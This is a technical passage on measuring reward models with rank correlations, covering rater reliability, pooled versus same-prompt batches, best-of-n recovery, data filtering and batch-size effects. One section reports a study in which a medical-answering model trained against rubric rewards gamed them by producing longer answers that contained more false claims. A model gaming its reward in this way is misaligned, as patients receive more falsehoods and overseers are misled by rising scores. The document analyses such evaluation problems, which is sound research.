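$$\text{observed correlation} \approx \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

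In *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Traub credits this correction to Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is also named. The correction is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rank correlation.

HelpSteer2 reports an initial agreement between raters of 0.465 on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that is normally close to the correlation between two raters. If we use this figure as the reliability of one rater's labels, a reward model with a rank IC of 0.80 against error-free labels would have a rank IC of about $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.465} = 0.55$ against one rater's labels. Averaging three raters raises the reliability to $3(0.465)/(1 + 2(0.465)) = 0.72$ and the rank IC to 0.68. A perfect reward model would have a rank IC of 0.68 with one rater and 0.85 with three.

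Adding more prompts doesn't help with this. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, warns that more observations do not remove the bias, so a thousand extra prompts would only give a more precise estimate of 0.55. An evaluator can instead pay another rater to label the same prompts, whereas an investor can't rerun a month to average out the luck in its returns.

Dividing the observed rank IC by the square root of the labels' reliability gives an estimate of the true rank IC. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays cautions that corrected correlations are not comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests, and are no substitute for better measurement. The correction is most useful for telling whether a low rank IC comes from bad labels or a bad reward model.

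Random errors in the labels shrink every reward model's coefficient by the same factor, so the order of models scored on the same batches stays the same on average. A bias that raters share is more harmful. If they all favour long answers, their agreement makes the reliability look high, and a reward model that also favours long answers gets too high a rank IC. Averaging labels from more raters with the same bias doesn't remove it.

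### How much people agree

Cohen's kappa and related statistics measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Published values for preference data vary widely.

| Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| MultiPref pairs, four people each, before filtering | Kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs, before filtering | Kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer volunteers ranking three responses | Kappa 0.38 |
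| Pairs of long research reports, three experts each (2026) | Kappa 0.43; 71.4% raw agreement |
| 120 answer pairs, five people each (November 2026) | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Kappa 0.89 |
| 300 responses, nine raters (September 2026) | Mean correlation 0.97 |

The unfiltered figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the individual annotations behind the two datasets.

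The very high figure of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference is partly due to filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This kind of selection can create agreement even among random votes. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins always match, so keeping the best three would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale they used, but 0.89 is still a much better measure of agreement among the retained votes than among annotators in general. Likewise, a rank IC computed on filtered data applies only to the pairs that people found easy to judge.

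The highest figure in the table comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compared the ratings of two language model judges with human ratings of 300 responses. Correlations that high usually mean that the responses differed plainly in quality, so they are a poor guide to how well a judge can rank two good responses.

When two people disagreed in the 120-pair study, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, one of them had called a tie 63% of the time. When both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. People's own judgments also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The sample is small, but the result supports the rank IC's light penalty for swapping adjacent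 ranks.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues for pass/fail marks on the grounds that people disagree most about borderline ratings. It contrasts ratings that had a kappa below 0.1 with a yes/no checklist on which people agreed about 89% of the time. The two numbers are on different scales, though, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If 90% of the answers on a checklist are "yes", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time.

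Researchers sometimes treat human agreement as the highest score a model could get. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats its 71.4% human agreement as a practical upper bound, which would put its own scorer's 65.7% close to the limit. The limit is probably higher, because the final label is the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's vote. If every expert had the same chance of picking the better report in every pair, 71.4% agreement would imply that this chance was 83%, and a perfect scorer would match 92% of the majority labels. The limit would be 71.4% only in the opposite extreme, in which the experts are unanimous on 43% of the pairs and toss coins on the rest.

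Estimates of the share of wrong labels also need care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF, a popular early dataset of human choices, and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong at random, no model could predict new ones with much more than 52% accuracy. Yet Cui and colleagues' reward model, whose training data included part of SHP, reached 73.7%. Either the estimate is too high or many of the "wrong" labels follow a pattern that a model can learn, rather than being random noise.

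### Disagreement that is not noise

Two careful labellers can disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found real conflict over which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these pairs to identify the causes. Differences over length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses ran to 356 and 53 words. Unclear prompts contributed to about 20% of the disagreements, and outright errors in a response contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

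The authors conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. That may be right, but reading the pairs can't fully establish it, since a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any choice. A better test would be whether people make the same choices when asked again. The 68% figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency.

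Taste and error have the same effect on the arithmetic. Suppose several people each rank the same batch without ties. The average of the reward model's rank ICs with each person is then

$$\overline{\rho} = r \times \sqrt{W},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the model's ranks and the average human ranks. $W$ is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel out. Both random mistakes and opposed tastes lower $W$.

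The meaning of the average label depends on whether people disagree by mistake or because their preferences differ. Suppose 60% of people rank five responses from A to E, and the other 40% rank them from E to A. The average ranks are 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, which is the majority's order. A reward model that follows this order has a rank IC of 1 with the averaged labels, 1 with each member of the majority and −1 with everyone else, so its average over people is only 0.2. The score of 1 is the right one to report if the minority simply made mistakes, but if they meant what they said, it hides the fact that the model ranks the responses backwards for 40% of users.

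Reward models tend to miss such conflicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, and it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 0.86 when most considered the pair tied. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) examines a remedy in which the reward model predicts a spread as well as an average score. The rank IC does not take the predicted spread into account, because it uses only the order of the average scores.

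### One label for everyone or one for each group

Averaging the labels reduces random error. It also gives a chatbot that answers everyone the same way the single ranking of candidates it needs, and the average label is a reasonable choice for that ranking. Separate labels for each group are also expensive. Three raters for each of four groups means 12 ratings per response, and an evaluator who uses fewer raters will see differences between groups that are only noise.

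Scoring each group separately makes more sense when a product can adapt to its users. An evaluator would compute the rank IC for each group from that group's labels and report the lowest value along with the mean. Recent benchmarks go further and test whether a reward model can follow an individual's preferences.

*RMGAP* does this by stating the preference in the prompt. Each instance has four responses in different styles and a tailored prompt for each style, so every response is the right answer once. One response might be a terse legal definition of armed robbery, and another a chatty explanation for teenagers. A reward model that ignores the stated preference ranks the four responses identically each time and gets exactly 50% pairwise accuracy. The best of 24 models reached 70% and ranked the right response first about 49% of the time. Under the pass/fail formula, the best model's mean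 rank IC is $0.40 \times 0.77 = 0.31$, out of a possible 0.77.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one response meets a particular user's stated criteria and the other avoids them. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy. By default the models saw only the question and the responses, so their success came from something other than personalisation. Ma and colleagues point to the overlap between personal criteria and general quality. In their human ratings, which support this explanation, the rejected responses scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower out of 5 on general qualities and over 3 points lower on the personal criteria. Adding the user's past questions to the input made the reward models worse, but results recovered when a separate model turned that history into a list of likely criteria.

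Both benchmarks rely on preferences that language models wrote into the data or helped to construct. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead asked 87 people to judge pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. One answer in each pair used their personal details and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%. On the 291 pairs with a clear preference, existing reward models predicted the user's choice with an average accuracy of 58.8%, or a mean rank IC of 0.18. A small model trained on other users' choices reached an accuracy of 72.8%, or a rank IC of 0.46. The automatic judges favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did, and this error would have gone unnoticed if the labels had come from another language model.

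## Batches from one prompt and batches that mix prompts

An evaluator has to decide which responses to rank together. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has four rated responses. Ranking each prompt's responses separately gives 1,000 same-prompt coefficients to average, while ranking all 4,000 responses together gives a single mixed-prompt coefficient. The two figures can differ widely, even in sign, because the mixed-prompt figure also depends on whether the reward model gives higher scores on prompts whose responses are better overall.

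### How the correlation splits

Most responses to an easy question are good, and responses to a hard one are usually worse. Each label therefore has two parts, the average label for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Scores divide in the same way. For response $i$ to prompt $x$, with score $S$ and label $L$,

$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + u_{x,i}, \qquad L_{x,i} = \bar L_x + v_{x,i}.$$

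The deviations $u$ and $v$ average zero within every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages. The covariance of scores and labels is then the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the deviations, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_L} \;+\; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_L)}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. $B_S$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and $B_L$ is the same share for labels.

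If both shares are 80%, the averages have a weight of 0.8 and the deviations a weight of 0.2. A reward model with perfect prompt averages would get a correlation of 0.8 even if it ranked responses to the same prompt at random. A model that was perfect within prompts but random between them would get 0.2.

The formula also holds for a mixed-prompt rank IC if $S$ and $L$ are each response's ranks in the whole batch. But $r_{\text{within}}$ is not quite the mean of the same-prompt rank ICs, because it gives more weight to prompts whose responses differ widely instead of weighting every prompt equally.

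### The constant that training leaves free

Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the prompt averages of the scores, since a reward model $r(x,y)$ and a shifted version

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

have exactly the same loss, whatever function of the prompt $c$ may be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as data filters, set out what follows. Same-prompt comparisons stay as they were, but the shift can reorder responses to different prompts and move $B_S$ anywhere from 0 to just below 1.

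The mixed-prompt correlation can therefore vary widely even if a model's same-prompt rankings never change. If $c(x)$ is very large and follows the average labels, the correlation approaches $\sqrt{B_L}$, and if it runs the opposite way, the correlation approaches $-\sqrt{B_L}$. When 81% of the variance in labels lies between prompts, the range is roughly −0.9 to 0.9. Reward models trained to predict ratings are more constrained, because their loss compares each score with a specific rating.

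In the following example, a person rates six responses from 0 to 100, three to an easy prompt and three to a hard one, and two reward models score the same responses.

| Response | Human rating | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 95 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Easy prompt, B | 90 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Easy prompt, C | 85 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard prompt, D | 50 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Hard prompt, E | 40 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
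| Hard prompt, F | 30 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Rank IC on each prompt | | −1 | 1 |
| Rank IC on all six responses | | 0.54 | −0.54 |

Model P ranks the responses to each prompt backwards, so best-of-n selection with it would always show the user the worst one. It still has a positive mixed-prompt rank IC because it scores the easy prompt's responses above the hard prompt's. Model Q ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly but has a negative mixed-prompt rank IC. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

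Subtracting 5 from Model Q's three scores on the hard prompt raises its mixed-prompt rank IC from −0.54 to 1 without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

### A respectable correlation with poor choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four responses: two from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-5, a general language model used here as a reward model. It scored each response separately from 0 to 100.

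The main outcome was recovery, the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that the judge achieved:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{mean label of judge's picks} - \text{mean label of random picks}}{\text{mean label of best responses} - \text{mean label of random picks}}.$$

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation of deviations within prompts | 0.27 |
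| Kendall's tau-b, averaged over prompts | 0.26 |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best response (25% by chance) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Same-prompt pairs with tied scores | 66.5% |

The first two rows are Pearson correlations. The average tau-b is the most similar in kind to a mean rank IC, and it agrees with the lower of the two Pearson correlations.

The gap arises because most of the variance is between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. With these shares in the formula above, the prompt averages contribute about 0.41 of the 0.47 correlation and the deviations only 0.06. A judge with the same prompt averages and no ability to rank responses to the same prompt would still have a correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would reach only about 0.63. The overall correlation therefore depends very little on how well the judge ranks responses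 to the same prompt, which is the one skill that best-of-n selection needs.

The gap narrows when the labels vary mainly within prompts. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, and the two correlations were 0.38 and 0.30.

Other judges showed the same pattern on a sample of 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

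| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. Landesberg shows that the two are equal if scores and labels follow a normal distribution and never tie. But they differed in a pilot with 24 prompts and four responses from a single language model, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. Nearly 70% of the pairs in that pilot had tied scores, and 24 prompts are too few for a reliable figure.

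### Where the labels came from

Landesberg took the reference labels from an earlier data release and didn't say who or what produced them. The source is probably *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, the same set of response sources, and quality scores from GPT-5 as labels. A remark in Landesberg's later paper implies that its main labels are human, but the match between the datasets makes that unlikely, so the results probably measure agreement with a language model.

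The later paper names the same dated version of GPT-5 as its judge, which is puzzling because GPT-5 would then have agreed with its own earlier scores at only 0.47, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them at 0.87. GPT-5 also had a recovery of 79.8% in a separate pilot on 40 prompts. The main judge scores may really have come from GPT-4.1-nano, the cheap judge in Landesberg and Narayan's study, though this is a guess. In another test, with GPT-5.2 supplying the labels, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main result. The arithmetic of the split holds whichever model produced the scores, but the 21% recovery is not good evidence about GPT-5 in particular.

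### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. When the scores tied, it had to choose between the responses at random. To measure how much information was lost in the ties, Landesberg showed the judge 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which was better.

| Method | Tied pairs | Recovery on pairs |
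|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference labels differed. When the judge compared these responses side by side, it almost always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Evidently, it could distinguish many of the responses that it scored equally when rating them separately.

The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, and these raised the recovery figures. Direct comparison also did worse when the judge had to pick one of four responses after comparing all six pairs. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

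Landesberg also rounded the separate scores to 20 levels, found no change in recovery, and concluded that coarse scores were not the whole problem. This test shows little, since the scores had only about 20 levels to begin with. In a more informative simulation from the same paper, going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, so 20 levels would have been enough if the judge had spread its scores across them. Ordinary reward models rarely produce ties, but they can still have a high mixed-prompt correlation and rank responses to the same prompt poorly.

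### When pooling hides a bad reward

Pooling prompts can also hide that a reward favours something harmful. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions. The reward came from rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A second model checked which criteria a response met.

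The researchers then took responses to 200 prompts from eight stages of training and measured how much of the rubric each response satisfied and how many incorrect claims it contained. When they pooled all the responses, higher rubric scores appeared either to go with fewer errors or to be unrelated to them. This was because responses to hard prompts satisfied less of the rubric and also contained more errors.

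To remove this effect, Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average over the eight stages from both quantities, a method known as within-prompt fixed effects. This left only the changes in responses to the same prompt, and the correlation between rubric satisfaction and incorrect claims became positive, at 0.18. The correlation was 0.20 for criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

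These correlations are weak, and they don't show that the model became more careless. Rubric satisfaction correlated much more strongly with the total number of claims (0.42) and hardly at all with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.03). Responses nearly tripled in length over training, and the longer ones contained more correct claims and more wrong ones. This is still a practical problem, because a patient who reads a longer answer with the same error rate sees more false statements. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled data would have seen no sign of this problem.

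### Filtering data across prompts

Differences between prompts are a distraction in best-of-n selection, but they are useful in data filtering. A developer who wants the best 30% of a large pool has to decide whether a mediocre answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their evaluation around this task. They pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of those responses. The main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses rated from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings gave 3.73. Selection by six publicly available reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

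To find out how much the prompt averages matter, the researchers trained sets of reward models that differed only in what they learned about those averages. For $n$ responses to one prompt, with scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, the squared-error loss splits in the same way as the correlation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

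The first term on the right trains the model to rank responses to the same prompt, and the last term trains it to match the prompt's average rating. The researchers trained one version of the reward model with both terms, one with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and one without the last term. They trained each version five times at two sizes, using 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, and tested them on another 1,123.

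| Parameters | Prompt averages in training | Pairwise accuracy | Mean rating of selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | Left out | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | Left out | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version without prompt averages had the highest same-prompt pairwise accuracy, but the version with correct averages selected better responses. A developer who chose a filter by same-prompt accuracy would therefore have picked one that selected worse responses. The advantage of correct averages was 0.118 points at the larger size and 0.095 at the smaller, and appeared in all five training runs at each size. The larger figure is about 12% of the gap between random selection and the best possible selection on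 this test.

A related experiment used pairs from HelpSteer2 and included Bradley–Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those the Bradley–Terry model selected, although their pairwise accuracies were about the same (0.681 and 0.668). More than half of this advantage must have a cause other than the free constant, because the model trained on shuffled averages also beat the Bradley–Terry model, by about 0.10 points.

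### What subtracting prompt averages does

The prompt averages of the scores appear to carry useful information, because selection got worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them. For each HelpSteer prompt, they had two other language models write 12 extra responses, scored these with each of the six available reward models, and subtracted the average from the scores of the four original responses. This left all same-prompt rankings unchanged, but the average rating of the selected 30% fell for every reward model, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

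The largest fall was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Subtraction replaced half of the responses it had selected. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, so the average over all selected responses fell by 0.33 points. Subtraction also worsened selection by two Claude models acting as judges. On IFEval, a separate test, it lowered the share of selected responses that followed their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on news summaries, where one of the six reward models showed none.

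Even in the three reward models trained only on preference pairs, the average scores seem to contain information about how human ratings differ between prompts. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. Part of that correlation comes from using the same four responses for both averages. Taking the model's average from two of the responses and the human average from the other two reduced the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.31. The models still did fairly well, since human averages from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about the difference between good and bad responses also affects its scores across prompts.

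The same averages can be pure noise on other data. In HelpSteer2, human ratings barely vary between prompts, while 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores is between prompts. Setting $B_L$ to zero reduces the formula to $r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-B_S}$, so the mixed-prompt correlation is 60% to 81% of the within-prompt one. Mixing prompts can therefore make a reward model look worse than it is, as well as better.

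Raw scores favour prompts that already have good responses. After the subtraction, the six models selected 29 to 102 fewer responses, out of 454, from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. A developer who needs training examples for difficult prompts might prefer this selection despite its lower average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained language models on data filtered in each way and found no difference between the resulting models. But neither filter led to a noticeable improvement over the starting model, so the experiment was unlikely to show which filter was better.

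### Choosing the batch

Whether to use batches from one prompt or batches that mix prompts depends on whether the reward model's user will ever compare responses to different prompts. A simple test is whether adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores would change the outcome. If it would, the evaluation needs mixed-prompt batches.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a constant added to one prompt | Suitable batch |
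|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | Same-prompt |
| Keeping the best response to every prompt as training data | None | Same-prompt |
| Reinforcement learning that compares responses to one prompt | None | Same-prompt |
| Keeping the top 30% of a pool | Changes which responses stay | Mixed-prompt |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass | Mixed-prompt |

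The third row describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method Mahmoud and colleagues used. It draws several responses to a prompt, 16 in their case, and rewards each one by how its score compares with the group's average, so a constant added to every score in the group cancels out. PPO usually subtracts an estimate of the prompt's expected score, which has a similar effect. The table leaves out comparisons of whole language models, for which Landesberg considers an overall correlation reasonable.

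Mixed-prompt batches need labels that mean the same thing on every prompt. Ratings and pass/fail marks can roughly meet this requirement, but choices between two responses to the same prompt cannot, because they don't show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor. Most preference data are therefore unsuitable for evaluating a filter, however many pairs they contain.

Same-prompt batches leave out prompts whose responses all have the same rating, because the rank IC is undefined for them. HelpSteer's test set has 57 such prompts out of 378. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that choosing among nine reward models by the quality of the responses they selected, instead of by same-prompt accuracy, raised the average rating by 0.04 points on new prompts. The gain disappeared when they removed those 57 prompts. Same-prompt rankings don't help a filter decide whether to keep four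 equally good responses or four equally bad ones.

Filtering by a fixed score needs a further check, because even a perfect mixed-prompt ranking doesn't show where to put the cutoff. Cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoffs kept 46% to 60% of the responses for five of the six reward models.

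## How the size and make-up of a batch change the coefficient

An evaluator who uses only same-prompt batches still has to decide how many responses to put in each batch, which language models write them, and which responses to leave out. Each choice changes the rank IC, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same. In the calculations below, the rank IC of a single reward model ranges from 0.18 to 0.74.

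### Smaller batches give lower coefficients

If no responses tie, the average rank IC over many random batches of $n$ responses approaches

$$E[\text{rank IC}] = \frac{3\tau + (n-2)\rho_s}{n+1},$$

where $\tau$ and $\rho_s$ are the Kendall and Spearman correlations in an unlimited supply of similar responses. The formula appears in work by de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, who credit it to statisticians writing around 1950.

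Tau enters the formula because ranks come from comparisons between responses. A response's rank by score comes from comparing its score with those of the $n-1$ other responses, and its rank by label comes from comparing labels in the same way. Multiplying the two ranks combines every score comparison with every label comparison. A combination contributes to tau if both comparisons involve the same other response, and to $\rho_s$ if they involve different ones. Only one combination in $n-1$ involves the same other response, so tau matters a lot in small batches and hardly at all in large ones.

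For normally distributed scores and labels with a Pearson correlation of $r$, tau is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$ and $\rho_s$ is $\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac{r}{2}$. This gives the following mean rank ICs:

| Underlying correlation | 2 responses | 4 responses | 16 responses | Very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

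A reward model with an underlying correlation of 0.6 gets a coefficient of 0.41 on pairs, while one with a correlation of 0.5 gets 0.46 on batches of 16, so someone who compared the two published figures would choose the worse model.

Averaging over more batches of four doesn't remove the shortfall, because the coefficient has the same expected value, 0.39, in every batch. It only makes the estimate of 0.39 more precise. Investors can ignore the shortfall, since it is less than 0.001 with 500 stocks in a month.

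There are a few ways around it. Kendall's tau has the same expected value at every batch size, as Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, set out for normal data. An evaluator who wants to compare 16-response batches with four-response batches can also draw random groups of four from the larger ones. Or the evaluator can compute both coefficients and solve the formula for the large-batch value:

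$$\rho_s = \frac{(n+1)\times\text{mean rank IC} - 3\times\text{mean tau}}{n-2}.$$

With four responses, a mean rank IC of 0.393 and a mean tau of 0.333 can be used to recover a $\rho_s$ of 0.48. The calculation requires at least three responses, because a pair contains no information about $\rho_s$ beyond tau.

### Responses of similar quality are harder to rank

An employer that tests job applicants sees the later performance of only those it hires. If it hires the best scorers, their scores are close together, and the test seems to predict performance worse than it would among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, range restriction also creates artificial differences between studies, because some groups are more restricted than others.

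The same thing happens to a reward model when the responses in a batch are about equally good. Its errors are as large as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. If the standard deviation of quality changes by a factor of $u$, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}.$$

This is the correction that R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* calls Thorndike Case 2. People normally use it to estimate the correlation in the full group from that in the restricted one, but it works in both directions. *Direct Selection* calls the factor the u-ratio and describes values below 1 as range restriction and values above 1 as range enhancement.

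Halving the spread of quality lowers a correlation of 0.5 to $0.25/\sqrt{0.8125} = 0.28$. Doubling the spread raises it to 0.76. Combining these values with the formula for batch size gives the mean rank IC of one reward model under twelve different test designs:

| Spread of quality | 2 responses | 4 responses | 16 responses | Very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
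| Original | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Double | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't prevent this. *Beyond Correlation* (2024), a paper on automatic measures of audio quality, split speech recordings into two or four groups by their human ratings and recomputed the correlations within each group. Both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients differed markedly from their values on the full data.

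Gross and Fleischman give the conditions for this correction, as applied to a selection test, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. For a reward model, the average score must rise in a straight line with quality, the errors must be equally large at every level of quality, and the choice of responses must depend on quality alone. The formula is also exact only for Pearson's correlation. In addition, $u$ refers to real quality, but an evaluator sees only labels. Rater error adds to the spread of the labels and doesn't shrink when the responses become more alike, so the labels understate how much the range has narrowed.

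### One language model or several

Best-of-n selection normally draws all its candidates from one language model. Many test sets instead combine responses from models of different strength, which probably widens the range of quality and raises the coefficient. If the spread in quality among the mixed responses is twice that among repeated responses from one strong model, a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 on the test set would have a correlation of only 0.28 when selecting among the strong model's responses.

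Landesberg's experiments allow a rough check. GPT-4.1-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.47 when the four responses came from two Llama models under varying instructions. In the 24-prompt pilot, where a single Llama model wrote all four responses, its correlation was 0.29. A 42% smaller spread of quality would be enough to explain the drop. But the pilot was small, and its reference labels, which came from GPT-5.2, may explain part of the difference.

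Landesberg also tested other datasets with four responses per prompt. The within-prompt correlation was 0.63 on 300 prompts from *RewardBench 2*, which draws on 20 language models, and 0.30 on 512 maths problems where a single model wrote all the responses to each problem. The correlation is expected to be higher when the responses come from several models, but these datasets also differ in subject and in how they label responses.

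A lower coefficient among good responses therefore may not mean that the scorer judges them badly. In machine translation, researchers judge an automatic metric by how well its scores for translation systems correlate with human scores. In a 2019 evaluation, the correlations for seven of 18 language pairs fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and were near zero or negative with only four systems left. This looked like evidence that the metrics failed on good systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) repeated the analysis with a fixed-size window that moved from the worst systems to the best, and found no consistent trend with quality. The results were also extremely unstable with four systems at a time. BLEU's correlation for German–English went from 1 to −1 when the window moved up by one system. They suggest that the low values may be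 because the systems were close in quality.

### One bad response

A single terrible response can make a reward model look accurate even if it can't distinguish between the good responses. In this example, a person rates responses A to D at 90, 88, 86 and 84, and E at 10. The reward model always ranks E last.

| Order of A to D by score | Rank IC without E | Rank IC with E |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
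| Random (average) | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, D, A, B | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | 0 |

Adding E halves the distance between the coefficient and 1. E has the same rank in both lists, so the sum of squared rank differences doesn't change, but the divisor $n(n^2-1)$ rises from 60 to 120. More generally, if $n$ is the number of responses including the bad one,

$$1-\rho_{\text{with}} = \frac{n-2}{n+1}\,(1-\rho_{\text{without}}).$$

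The effect fades in larger batches. A reward model that orders 16 good responses at random averages a coefficient of 0.17 when a bad one is added. De Winter and colleagues added a single point to a sample of 200 and moved it around a wide grid. Spearman's correlation stayed between 0.204 and 0.233, compared with 0.222 without the point. This supports calling the measure robust in samples of that size, but the result doesn't carry over to a batch of five.

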